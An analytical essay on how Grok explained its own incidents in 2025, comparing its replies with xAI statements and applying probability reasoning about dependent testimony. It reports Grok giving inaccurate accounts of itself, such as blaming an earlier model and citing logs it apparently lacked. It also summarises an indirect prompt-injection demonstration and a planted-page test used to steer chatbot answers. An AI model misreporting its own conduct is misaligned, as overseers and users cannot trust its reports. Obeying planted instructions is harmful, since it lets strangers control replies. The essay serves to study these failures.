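Posts can also steer a reply without any search, as in xAI's account of the failure of 8 July, which it posted late the following Friday night. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update that had restored "deprecated code", or old code it had meant to retire. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. The company wrote that during this time the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The old code included instructions to match the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human".

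This is good evidence that users' posts can dominate what @grok writes, but weaker evidence that Grok repeats their claims about its own history. The posts supplied attitudes and slurs, and xAI did not describe Grok taking facts about itself from them. The company also wrote that it had removed the code, so the same fault should not have affected the August replies.

At around 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, before xAI had published its findings, Grok described the posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact. xAI later traced the problem to code upstream of the bot, not to an older model. After xAI published that account, Grok's explanation changed to match it. In a reply that Engadget quotes, Grok wrote that a bug had "let deprecated code turn me into an unwitting echo" of extremist posts, and that "we" had fixed it.

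The second explanation uses xAI's technical term and diagnosis, with "@grok" changed to "me". Grok is very unlikely to have arrived at "deprecated code" independently, because it had given a different cause no more than four days earlier. It probably took the phrase from xAI's statement, which it could have found in a search or in the thread, though xAI could also have put the explanation in its system prompt. Grok's reply was roughly right because xAI's account was informed. On 11 August, Grok had no company statement about the cause to repeat.

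### Planted pages and false rumours

Traces show that Grok retrieves material about itself, but not how little support a claim needs before a chatbot will repeat it. The best evidence on that comes from people who planted a claim and waited to see whether chatbots would repeat it.

Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, noted in February 2025 that Grok 3 on X apparently searched for relevant posts before every response. Fabian Stelzer, an X user, had exploited this in one such demonstration by posting a made-up word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap", with an instruction in disguised lettering. When a user put that word into a question, Grok replied with a haiku praising an AI service called Glif. The word existed nowhere else, so the post must have been the source. This technique, in which an attacker hides a command in text that the model will retrieve, is called indirect prompt injection. The demonstration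 shows that a single post from an ordinary account could determine a reply. Because it relied on a hidden command and a unique keyword, it doesn't show that Grok would repeat rumours or how often ordinary posts have such an effect.

A year later Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within about 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were presenting the claim as fact. That is far too soon for the chatbots to have learned it in training, so they must have found the article by searching.

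Germain's test was small, and he chose a subject on which other pages were unlikely to contradict him, so it is a poor guide to how chatbots treat well-documented subjects. It is more relevant to the first hour after an incident, when the only text about the cause is what people have just made up. The comparison is still imperfect, because Germain's page was one confident article, whereas users guessing at the reason for a suspension may disagree and may make clear that they are guessing.

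In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain contrasted tricking chatbots with the older practice of tricking search engines. A search engine shows the page that a claim comes from, so someone who finds Germain's own website calling him the champion has an obvious reason to doubt it. He also mentioned a study of requests for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

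On 25 February 2026, an anonymous reader posted Grok's answer to the hot-dog question in a comment on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. By then the press had covered the experiment, and Grok's answer repeated that coverage, calling the article "deliberately fake" and describing how the other chatbots had fallen for it. The answer still began by naming Germain as the reigning, if self-proclaimed, champion. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the change is what one would expect if Grok's answer depends on what is online at the time. Grok's August explanations changed in a similar way after newspapers wrote about the suspension.

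Other tests used false claims that were already circulating. Al-Monitor (2025) reports a study of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when a rumour spread on social media that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Users asked the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X whether it was true, and both wrongly confirmed it. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) summarises research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that ten leading chatbots, including Grok, were prone to repeating falsehoods, such as Russian disinformation. Neither result proves that the chatbots took the claims from a search. They could also have wrongly answered "yes" because the question suggested it.

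From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They did this just before publishing their own check, when the false claim was online but Full Fact's correction was not, which resembles the early stage of an incident. The chatbots made multiple errors, such as accepting AI-generated political banners as real and a fake council poster as official. The neutral phrasing makes it harder to attribute these errors to the wording of the questions.

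Better models may not solve this by themselves. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna that tested how well leading models assign detailed accuracy ratings. Without web search, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that runs to 1 and gives each rating category equal weight. They still performed poorly with web search and advanced reasoning, but did better when given high-quality evidence that people had selected beforehand. Nobody could have selected such evidence about the 11 August suspension, because X had not published the cause.

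### The instruction against searching

xAI's remedy in July 2025 was to change Grok 4's instructions. One new line, as Willison records, required responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another, in a separate file, dealt with the surname problem. It applied to questions about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences", and told the model that for these "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Grok was to trust its own knowledge and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked", which suggests that users had been getting round the first version by requesting a search. According to The Decoder, a developer's comment in the prompt also promised "a fix to the underlying model".

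This is sensible for opinions and surnames, but less so for incidents. The model has no information of its own about why X suspended it. If it is told to trust its own knowledge and not search, it won't repeat coverage from search results, but it may still confabulate a reason. The instruction also doesn't stop it from repeating theories already in the thread. And it is debatable whether a question about a suspension concerns Grok's behaviour at all, since X imposed the suspension.

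It is unknown whether the instruction applied to the @grok bot in August. The file Willison identified was for Grok 4, the 15 July statement covered only Grok 4, and xAI keeps separate prompts for the assistant and the bot. Even the published files would not settle the question, because they have been incomplete before. xAI blamed the July failure on a line about not being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison pointed out that this line had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published.

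Grok's behaviour suggests that no effective ban was in force. One of its answers from the day after the suspension refers to Grok in the third person and reads like a summary of news coverage. The user or the thread could have supplied the material, but a search is the simpler explanation.

Grok probably echoed public posts or news reports in at least some of its August 2025 explanations. It had looked itself up in July, it relied heavily on X, and chatbots often repeat claims that have very little support. This doesn't prove that any particular reply echoed a post or report, because the replies didn't include search traces, and a model can produce phrases like "inappropriate posts" or "a platform glitch" without reading any coverage.

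The instructions have changed since. SpaceXAI last updated its public collection of prompts on 18 November 2025, and that was still the latest version in September 2026. The unofficial collection contains a more recent prompt, for Grok 4.2, dated 17 February 2026. It tells the model not to search for or rely on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok responses", but only when a user asks for a personal opinion on a contentious political topic that needs no search. It has no line about Grok's identity or behaviour, so it would leave Grok free to search for the reason for a suspension. (In July 2025 xAI kept the broader instruction in a second file, and an unofficial copy of the main prompt could miss such a file.)

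An older prompt in *grok*, the August 2024 prompt for Grok 2, comes closer to what the situation needed. It included the line "You do not have access to internal X/Twitter data and systems" and an instruction not to speculate about private information on accounts or the platform's inner workings. The collection's copies of the Grok 4 prompt from July 2025 and the Grok 4.2 prompt from February 2026 contain neither.

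## Telling an echo from an invention, a prompted answer or a real disclosure

In the Marlow example, the reply is an echo because the model took "I was suspended for my statements about the mayor" from a stranger's post. The same sentence could have had other origins. If the model had produced a likely-sounding reason without any source, the reply would be confabulation. If the user had asked "Were you suspended for what you said about the mayor?" and the model had simply agreed, it would be a prompted answer. The reply would be a disclosure from inside access only if the company had connected Marlow to its enforcement records and the model had read the reason there.

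Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether it is an echo, an invention, a prompted answer or a real disclosure, but each leads to different expectations about the surrounding texts and about what the chatbot tells other people.

| Origin | Wording | Timing | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Phrases, details or mistakes from an earlier public text | Only after that text appears; changes when the public story changes | Replies agree as far as the public texts agree |
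| Confabulation | Stock phrases that fit many incidents, or precise details that nobody can trace | Any time, even before anyone has published a theory | Varies from run to run, unless one guess is much likelier than the rest |
| Prompted answer | Terms and assumptions from the question | Any time | Changes when the question suggests something else |
| Disclosure | Details that outsiders lacked and that records later confirm | Can come before any public account; stops when the access ends | The same for different users and differently worded questions |

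Many replies combine more than one of these types, so it is safer to judge each claim separately. A claim's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true, since a chatbot can repeat an accurate report or guess correctly.

Grok's claim on 8 July 2025 that its antisemitic posts came from "an earlier model iteration" looks like a fairly clear confabulation. CBS News reported that Grok also wrote "As Grok 3, I condemn Nazism". Grok 3 was still the current version, so it had probably written the posts itself. Blaming an earlier version is a common excuse for software faults, and a model could produce it without reading anything about the incident.

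### The tests and their limits

The simplest test is timing, because a reply cannot echo a text that nobody had yet published. But the test depends on finding the earliest public account, which may be a guess posted by a user with few followers and never reported in a newspaper. A reply that came after the coverage is less conclusive, because a chatbot with real access to the records could also have answered then.

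Editors comparing the wording of several copies of a lost manuscript look for shared mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which. Correct passages help little, since any careful copy has them. But if two manuscripts leave out the same line, or garble the same name in the same odd way, one scribe probably copied the other or both used a third copy with the mistake in it. Likewise, a detail in a chatbot's reply that is wrong, or that belongs to a different incident, is better evidence of copying than a correct one. The method is weaker for chatbots because language models have learned the stock phrases of company apologies and can produce them without copying any particular apology. They also paraphrase, so an echo may share hardly a word with its source. And without dates, a shared mistake doesn't show who copied whom.

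A search trace is more direct, as Willison's traces of Grok looking up Musk's opinions showed. But it records only what the model read, not which parts shaped the answer, and it may omit the system prompt and the thread.

A tester can also ask the same question with search turned off. If Marlow blames its posts about the mayor when it can search, and offers only vague guesses when it can't, that explanation probably came from the search results. If Marlow gives the same reason without search, the reason came from the weights, the system prompt or the conversation. Replies vary, so the tester needs many runs with search and many without, using the same model at about the same time. The public has no obvious way to turn off search for the @grok bot, and the versions of Grok that developers can use are set up differently. If the test is done months later, a newer model may have learned the news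 stories in training and could repeat them without searching.

To detect a prompted answer, the tester asks the question neutrally and then with opposite suggestions. Users of X did something close to this in January 2026, after Grok had generated sexualised images of minors. One asked it to "issue a defiant non-apology" and another to "write a heartfelt apology note". *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (Orland, 2026) reports that Grok supplied both. The requests clearly determined the attitude of each reply, but they may not explain all of the content. The apology, as quoted in Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026), also gave a date for the incident and claimed that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

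If a chatbot gives the same explanation even when prompts suggest opposite ones, that is evidence that the prompts didn't produce it. This isn't evidence that the chatbot has inside information, because a chatbot repeating the news would be just as consistent if every newspaper gave the same reason.

Finally, a tester can plant a marker, a harmless made-up detail, on a single page and see whether it turns up in replies. Stelzer did this with a nonsense word and Germain with a hot-dog championship. Because the detail exists nowhere else, its appearance in a reply is very hard to explain except by copying. A missing marker is only weak evidence against copying, since the model may not have found the page. The marker also has to be in place beforehand, and planting false details about a real incident would mislead people as well as chatbots.

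Timing and wording are the only usable evidence left for the 11 August incident, because nobody can rerun that day's model against that day's posts and X has not released the traces.

### "Inappropriate posts" and the statement of 8 July

One of Grok's replies shows what an echo looks like when its source is known. On 15 May 2025, xAI published a statement explaining why Grok had kept bringing up South African politics. VentureBeat prints the statement and Grok's reply about it. xAI wrote that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on 14 May, and Grok wrote that somebody had "tweaked my prompts without permission on May 14". xAI described "a specific response on a political topic" that violated its "core values", which Grok rendered as "a canned political response that went against xAI's values". The reply also mentioned the company's new round-the-clock monitoring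 team.

CNN describes this reply as a response to xAI's own post, so the statement was almost certainly in Grok's context. Grok still reworded nearly all of it and attributed the change to "some rogue employee", a phrase that does not appear in the statement.

The August reply about "inappropriate posts" can be compared in the same way with the statement the @grok account posted on 8 July, during the antisemitism scandal. The August wording below comes from Gizmodo, and the July wording comes from Bloomberg Government.

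| Grok's reply, 11 August | @grok statement, 8 July | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I was briefly suspended" | No equivalent | New; the "Yes" suggests that the question mentioned a suspension |
| "due to inappropriate posts" | "the inappropriate posts" | Same two words |
| "xAI has removed them" | "actively working to remove" | Same action, now complete |
| "implemented safeguards against hate speech" | "xAI has taken action to ban hate speech" | Same measure, reworded |
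| "I'm back" | No equivalent | New; fits the end of a suspension |
| "focused on truth-seeking" | "training only truth-seeking" | Same term |

Everything in the reply except the suspension and the return has a counterpart in the July statement, in almost the same order. Both texts also refer to xAI in the third person, as the party that took action.

Some of these matches are weak evidence of an echo. "Truth-seeking" is a slogan that xAI and Grok both used constantly, including in May. The order is also common, since apologies usually give the problem, then the remedy, then a reassurance. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) includes an account that Grok gave the magazine Fortune in May, which follows much the same order. In it Grok called its own behaviour "inappropriate", mentioned that many of the replies "have been removed", and said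 it had been adjusted to "focus on relevant, verified information". Grok gave this account nearly two months before the July statement existed, so it could evidently produce this kind of apology without drawing on that statement.

The better evidence of copying is that the claims fit July more closely than August, which is the kind of mistake copying produces. In July, offensive posts were spreading, xAI was deleting them, and the company announced that it was blocking hate speech. In August, X had suspended an account, and neither company had announced any deletions or safeguards. Some of Grok's replies did disappear on 11 August, so the claim about removal may have been partly true by accident.

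Another reply from 11 August makes the July scandal a more plausible source. In the denial quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* (2025), Grok traced the screenshot of its suspension to "a July 2025 glitch" and added that xAI had "fixed it, removed posts".

The "inappropriate posts" reply more likely than not reused the July statement or an article quoting it, but the combined evidence falls short of proof.

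The comparison cannot show how the old wording reached the reply. xAI had published the statement under the @grok name, so a search for Grok's own posts could have returned it. It could also have come from the thread, later training or the system prompt. In each case, the reply would describe what the company did about an incident in July and would contain no information about why X suspended the account in August.

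### The other August explanations

What follows is inference throughout, from wording and dates.

After "inappropriate posts", the reply with the clearest source is the one Grok gave AFP's reporter on 12 August. According to Justice Info, Grok blamed a July update that had made it "more engaging" and less "politically correct". Engadget quotes xAI's technical account of the July failure, which had named an instruction to "keep it engaging" and another about not being afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". The phrase "politically correct" alone would be weak evidence, because xAI had also told Grok in early July not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek notes, but the two phrases together, attached to a July update, are more distinctive. The reply also implies that the update was still affecting Grok in August, although xAI had said a month earlier that it had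 removed the old code. The reply is probably an echo of xAI's account, applied to the wrong incident.

The reply about antisemitic responses probably also comes from the July scandal, which antisemitic posts had caused. The replies that repeated Musk's "dumb error" almost certainly echo that week's posts and coverage, as does the one in The Hill that described what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts". Musk was responding to Grok's claims about Gaza, so the Gaza explanation must be older than his remark and cannot have come from it.

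The Gaza explanation is harder to classify. Grok's versions of it in the screenshots that Gizmodo saw, in The New Arab and in The Hill cite the same authorities in the same order: the International Court of Justice, the United Nations, Amnesty International and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem. Grok uses this list to argue that Israel is committing genocide, and it had been making that argument before the suspension. The repetition shows that Grok had a standard answer about Gaza, from its training or its earlier posts, but it isn't evidence of why X suspended the account. The claim that X suspended Grok for making this argument could have come from users' guesses or from the model.

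Grok claimed that pro-Israel groups had reported it in large numbers, "per X logs". The reference to logs is probably a confabulation, because in the same sentence Grok also cited "patterns in similar flag waves", which a chatbot reading actual reports would hardly need. The accusation itself may echo users' posts.

"Bugs or mass reports" and "platform glitch" are probably confabulations too. Either could explain the suspension of any account on any social network, and the first includes two possible causes. The denial, which begins "No, it's not true", looks like an answer to a user who asked whether a rumour was true. Without seeing that question, nobody can tell how much it led Grok to deny the suspension.

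The explanation about identifying someone in adult content may be a garbled echo of talk about Grok's last reply before the suspension, which had not identified anyone. The French reply about homicide statistics has no obvious source, and any label for it would be a guess.

None of the August replies contains a detail that outsiders lacked at the time and that X or xAI later confirmed.

### A possible disclosure in May 2025

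The May 2025 failure is a harder case because its cause was in text that the model could read. For several hours on Wednesday 14 May, Grok answered questions about baseball, cartoons and HBO's name changes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. When users asked why, Grok said its creators had instructed it to, which was the right kind of cause. CNBC reports that xAI first commented publicly a day later, on Thursday evening, and blamed a change to the prompt.

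Grok's replies in those two days vary a good deal as evidence of inside access, though this looks like a case of it. One of the questions behind CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) was "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?", which already contains most of the answer. On the Wednesday, Grok's replies to CNBC also cited posts by X users and news reports of its odd behaviour, and included the argument that the circumstances suggested a deliberate adjustment. A model with the instruction in its context could quote it without hedging with "appears" or citing news reports. These replies look like a mixture of prompting and echo, even though their conclusion was roughly right.

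Better evidence comes from a screenshot that Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, posted the same day. According to Defector, Grok gave her what it called "the verbatim instruction I received as part of my system prompt", which was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide'". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes more of the instruction as Grok reported it: "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated".

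That text would explain the strangest part of the behaviour, why the subject appeared in answers about baseball. It also fits xAI's later description of a change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions several replies to other people in which Grok said it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real and the song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated.

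Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* nevertheless warned against believing Grok's account to Tufekci, because all chatbots "hallucinate", or make things up. The warning is reasonable, since a model asked for its hidden instructions can invent plausible ones, and a user who asks after a day of strange replies about South Africa makes it obvious what they should be about. Platformer also calls a changed prompt "the leading theory" even before xAI's statement, partly because something similar had happened in February, so Grok could have found that theory on X.

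Grok's replies also often departed from the quoted instruction to accept the genocide as real. In the answer about HBO that Nolan and Smith reproduce, Grok wrote that courts attributed the attacks to general crime and that it was "skeptical of both narratives". The quotation could still be accurate, since models follow instructions unevenly and other parts of the prompt may have conflicted with this one. Newsday (2025) reports that the prompt xAI published that week included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical".

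xAI could have settled the question by publishing the altered prompt, but it gave no details of the change. The likeliest reading is that Grok did disclose the existence and subject of a real instruction to Tufekci. Its exact wording remains unconfirmed. Asking for the text many times, in new conversations with search off, would have been a good check while the instruction was in place, because a model copying from its context should return nearly the same words each time and a model inventing them should not.

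The long account Grok gave Fortune makes the same claim more confidently ("I was explicitly directed"), but it seems to have a different origin. Grok also said in that reply that the problem "has since been addressed" and that many of its posts were gone. The altered prompt is an unlikely source for either fact. The behaviour had apparently stopped by the time Nolan and Smith published on Thursday morning, so the instruction had probably gone from the context too. Grok may have been repeating its own replies from the day before, or reports of them. That same morning it told CNBC the opposite: "No, I wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". Both answers make sense if the model could no longer read the instruction and relied on the question and any search results.

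Grok also gave conflicting answers about who had made the change. When the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have done it, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, Justice Info reports. When a writer from Rolling Stone suggested Musk, Grok replied "I highly doubt it", according to VentureBeat. In that second case, Grok was not simply agreeing with the questioner. But a model's prompt contains the instruction and not the name of whoever typed it, so both answers were guesses.

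### The Holocaust reply and the "programming error"

Grok caused a second scandal that week. On Thursday 15 May a user asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the figure of six million but said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", although there is abundant primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records. On Friday another user asked why it had been sceptical. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes the reply, which attributed the scepticism to "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025". Another reply attributed it to a "programming error".

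The bot seems to have given this explanation first, and the company may never have given it. xAI's Thursday evening statement concerned one "specific response on a political topic" and did not mention the Holocaust. Neither xAI nor Musk answered The Guardian's request for comment for *Musk's AI bot Grok blames 'programming error' for its Holocaust denial* (2025). On 19 May, The Decoder noted that xAI had still not said whether the two incidents were connected. Ha (2025), in *Grok says it's 'skeptical' about Holocaust death toll, then blames 'programming error'*, wrote only that Grok was "presumably" referring to the change xAI had already announced. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, however, states that the company attributed the Holocaust reply to the change. It quotes no statement saying so, and may be presenting Grok's explanation as the company's.

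Grok was still partly repeating xAI. "Unauthorized change" and the date of 14 May match the company's statement of the evening before, and Grok's assurance that "measures are in place" resembles the company's promise of new measures. The connection with the Holocaust reply is not in the statement. Grok may have added it because the user wanted a reason and a recent, official-sounding one was available.

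A shared mistake supports this. In the "programming error" reply, which Futurism (2025) also quotes, Grok wrote that xAI had described the change as "a rogue employee's action". xAI's statement doesn't say that, and Gizmodo remarked at the time that it avoided saying outright that an employee was responsible. The phrase had appeared in Grok's own joking reply about the statement, and by Friday CNN had attributed it to xAI. Even earlier, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) had used "rogue employee" for the February incident. Grok therefore probably took its account of xAI's position from its earlier reply or from press coverage, and not from the statement alone.

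Grok's explanation could still be correct. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt may have made Grok distrust "mainstream narratives" in general, with the Holocaust reply as a side effect. But that description of the prompt seems to come from Grok's own account, and the standing instruction to be "extremely skeptical" could have produced the same reply without any unauthorised change. The dates also raise doubts about Grok's explanation. It gave the Holocaust reply on Thursday, but the remarks about South Africa had stopped on Wednesday. If xAI had restored the old prompt before the Holocaust reply, the change of 14 May could not have caused it.

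## When a second account adds evidence and when it only repeats the first

Suppose a user of X read several posts on 11 August 2025 blaming Grok's suspension on its comments about Gaza, and then saw Grok give the same reason. Whether Grok's answer should make the user more confident in that explanation depends on how Grok came to give it.

### Two witnesses, or a witness and a reader

A car hits a cyclist at a junction. A woman on the pavement tells the police that the driver went through a red light, and a man who was watching from a bus tells them the same. In another version, the man was at home when it happened, read the woman's statement that evening, and repeated it to the police. Either way, the police have two statements that the light was red. But the man on the bus had his own view of the light and could have contradicted the woman if she got the colour wrong, while the man at home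 would have repeated her mistake.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defines two accounts as independent if learning the first does not change the probability of the second, both when we suppose the claim is true and when we suppose it is false. The man on the bus comes close to meeting both conditions, but the man at home meets neither, because he says "red" if the woman does, whatever colour the light was.

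Both conditions start by assuming either that the claim is true or that it is false, because reliable witnesses tend to agree even if they have never met. Two people who are each right five times out of six must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question at least two times out of three. This agreement is harmless because it comes from both of them being right. The definition rules out any further tendency to agree, especially a tendency to make the same mistakes.

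People can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Barnett describes students who never look at each other's papers but get the same questions wrong because their teacher explained some topics badly. The teacher is a common source, a single origin for several accounts that seem separate. An account is independent testimony only if neither copying nor a common source explains why it agrees with another.

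Barnett also calculates how much independent agreement should raise confidence. If a student is right five times out of six and there is no other evidence, somebody who sees her answer should be about 83% confident in it. If a second, equally good student independently gives the same answer, the chance that both are right is 25/36 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36. Because they agree, one of these must have happened, so confidence should rise to 25/26, or about 96%. If the second student always copies the first, confidence should stay at 83%, and if he copies only sometimes, it should be between the two. Agreement can also justify more than 96% confidence, for example when two students have such different strengths that they almost never make the same mistake.

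### The Gaza explanation in numbers

In Grok's case, the same arithmetic is easier with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The student's answer has a ratio of 5, since she is five times as likely to give an answer when it is right as when it is wrong. To apply a ratio, one turns the claim's probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and turns the result back into a probability.

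This example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose the user is 20% confident that X suspended Grok because of its posts about Gaza, which makes the odds 20 to 80, or 0.25. The user then reads other people's speculation about Gaza. Suppose such speculation is twice as likely if the posts were the cause as if they weren't, perhaps because posts that lead to a suspension also tend to attract attention. The odds double to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

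Then Grok gives the same reason. A user who thinks Grok is an insider about as reliable as Barnett's student will multiply the odds by 5, raising the probability that the claim is true from 33% to 71%. But if Grok is only repeating the speculation, and would have done so whatever the real cause, its reply is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is then 1, and the user should stay at 33%.

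The user can't be certain that Grok is only repeating what it read. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it has inside access, in which case it states the true cause. Otherwise there is a 40% chance that it repeats the Gaza claim, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, the probability that Grok names Gaza is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.43. If the claim is false, a Grok with inside access would name something else, so the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The ratio is 0.43/0.38, about 1.13, which puts the probability that the claim is true at 36%.

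| What the user has seen or assumed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the Gaza claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 20% |
| Users' speculation | 2 | 33% |
| Speculation, then Grok as an insider | 5 for Grok's reply | 71% |
| Speculation, then Grok repeating it | 1 for Grok's reply | 33% |
| Speculation, then Grok with a 5% chance of inside access | About 1.13 for Grok's reply | 36% |

A ratio of 5 would require about a 62% chance of inside access, with the other assumptions unchanged. A chance that high is hard to defend because X describes no link between Grok and its enforcement records.

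The result also depends on how readily a chatbot without access would name the cause in question. If it would have named Gaza only 4% of the time, instead of 40%, the same 5% chance of access would give a ratio of about 2.3 and a probability of 54%. An explanation that outsiders would hardly ever come up with is therefore better evidence of access than an obvious one like Gaza. (A surprising explanation would usually also start at less than 20%, so the final figure might still be low.)

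The ratio of 1 for an echo applies to someone who has already taken the speculation into account. A user who has seen only Grok's reply learns something, because the reply suggests that people on X were blaming Gaza. An echo could raise that user's estimate from 20% to at most 33%, and they should then not count the speculation again when they come across it. Barnett similarly points out that an original document can still be useful to someone who has the photocopy, although the photocopy is of no use to someone who has the original.

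### A hundred matching replies

Grok answers many people, so a user might see the Gaza explanation in a hundred of its replies. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.13 for each reply would wrongly treat each one as new evidence. The combined ratio would be more than 200,000, which would raise the claim's probability from 33% to over 99.99%.

This is wrong because it treats each reply as having a separate 5% chance of inside access. X had connected Grok to its enforcement records either for all hundred replies or for none of them. If it had not, the replies all came from much the same posts and would tend to agree for that reason alone.

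The correct method is to treat the hundred replies as one piece of evidence. Suppose a chatbot without access has a 40% chance of naming Gaza once, and a 30% chance of naming it a hundred times in a row, because most of the posts it finds blame Gaza. The combined ratio is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30), or about 1.18, and the probability of the claim rises to 37%, one percentage point higher than after a single reply.

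A hundred matching replies would be stronger evidence of inside access if a chatbot without it usually gave varied answers. Even then, a single popular post that came up in every search, or a sentence in the system prompt, could also make the replies match. To learn much from the agreement, the user would first have to know how much Grok's answers vary when it has no inside information.

A chatbot's replies can vary without being independent of one another, though the variation can make it look as if the chatbot thought the question through afresh each time. In another of Barnett's examples, a student called Chad copies his classmate Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite of her answer. Nobody can predict Chad's answer with certainty from Beth's, and if she is good he will be right more often than not. Yet his answer gives no further evidence to someone who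 has seen hers, because it adds only the result of the die. Chance also affects which words a language model picks, and it has no more to do with X's reasons than the die has to do with logic. A chatbot that happens to pick up one post in one run and a different post in the next is like a student who tosses a coin to decide which of two classmates to copy.

### Why conflicting replies count against inside access

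If Grok had been able to read X's reason for the suspension, it would have had the same record each time somebody asked, so it should have named the same cause, perhaps in different words. Instead it gave several incompatible causes. The calculation above assumes that Grok would always state the true cause if it had inside access. On that assumption, two incompatible replies rule out inside access, and the ratio for the Gaza reply falls back to 1.

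A real chatbot with access might sometimes misread a record or ignore it. Suppose it would contradict itself this badly 10% of the time with access and 80% of the time without. The contradictions would then lower the probability that it has access from 5% to about 0.7%, and a reply blaming Gaza would raise the probability of the claim only from 33% to just under 34%.

The contradictions are evidence about Grok's access, but they don't make the Gaza claim less likely, because somebody who guesses three different causes may have guessed correctly the first time. The user should ignore the Gaza replies and go back to the 33% that the other evidence supported, but has no reason to go lower.

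Grok's own accounts contradicted each other on the main point. Different human witnesses also often disagree, but usually over details. Investigators can find these small differences reassuring because people who have rehearsed a story together tend to give accounts that match too closely.

Even if Grok had inside access for some replies and not others, users could not tell which replies came from the records, so no single reply would deserve much more trust. Such partial access probably occurred with the altered instruction in May 2025. It is a less natural explanation for the August replies, since X's reason for the suspension would not have changed during the day.

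### Goldman's argument about followers

The calculation treats Grok as either an insider or a source that repeats a claim regardless of its truth. Many people are neither, since they hear a claim from others and pass it on only if they find it credible. Philosophers disagree about how much weight their repetition adds to the claim.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone with no knowledge of a subject should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose X is the guru and Y is a follower. The argument can be set out in four steps:

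1. A listener should change their confidence in a claim according to the likelihood ratio of the evidence.
2. When X and Y both believe the claim, the ratio for both beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second ratio. The second ratio is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false.
3. A follower is just as likely to agree with X if the claim is false as if it is true.
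4. The second ratio is therefore 1, and the follower's belief adds nothing to X's.

The second step follows from the rules of probability, so anyone who accepts the first can avoid the conclusion only by challenging the third. The third step doesn't require the follower to agree with X every time. Goldman points out that the follower might agree only 80% or 40% of the time, and the agreement still adds no evidence if the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. He calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. In the calculation about Gaza, a Grok without inside access is a non-discriminating reflector of the users' posts, with an agreement rate of 40%.

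More followers add no evidence, since each one multiplies the odds by 1. Goldman applies this to rumours, arguing that hearing one from a second, third and fourth person adds nothing if they all accepted it uncritically.

Goldman allows two ways for a second source, Y, to add evidence to the account of a first source, X. Y can learn about the event without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X missed, and agree only after answering them. In either case, Y could have rejected the claim if X had been wrong. Goldman's argument therefore already allows for a dependent source that filters what it repeats, and much of the later dispute is about how common such sources are and what counts as filtering.

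### The replies by Coady and Lackey

Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute. Goldman assumes that a follower's agreement does not change the probability of the claim. But Y may follow X on a subject because Y knows that X is good at it. Y is then a meta-expert, someone who can tell who the experts are. For example, people who trust a particular weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. A newcomer who learns that sensible people trust this forecaster has some reason to believe her forecast.

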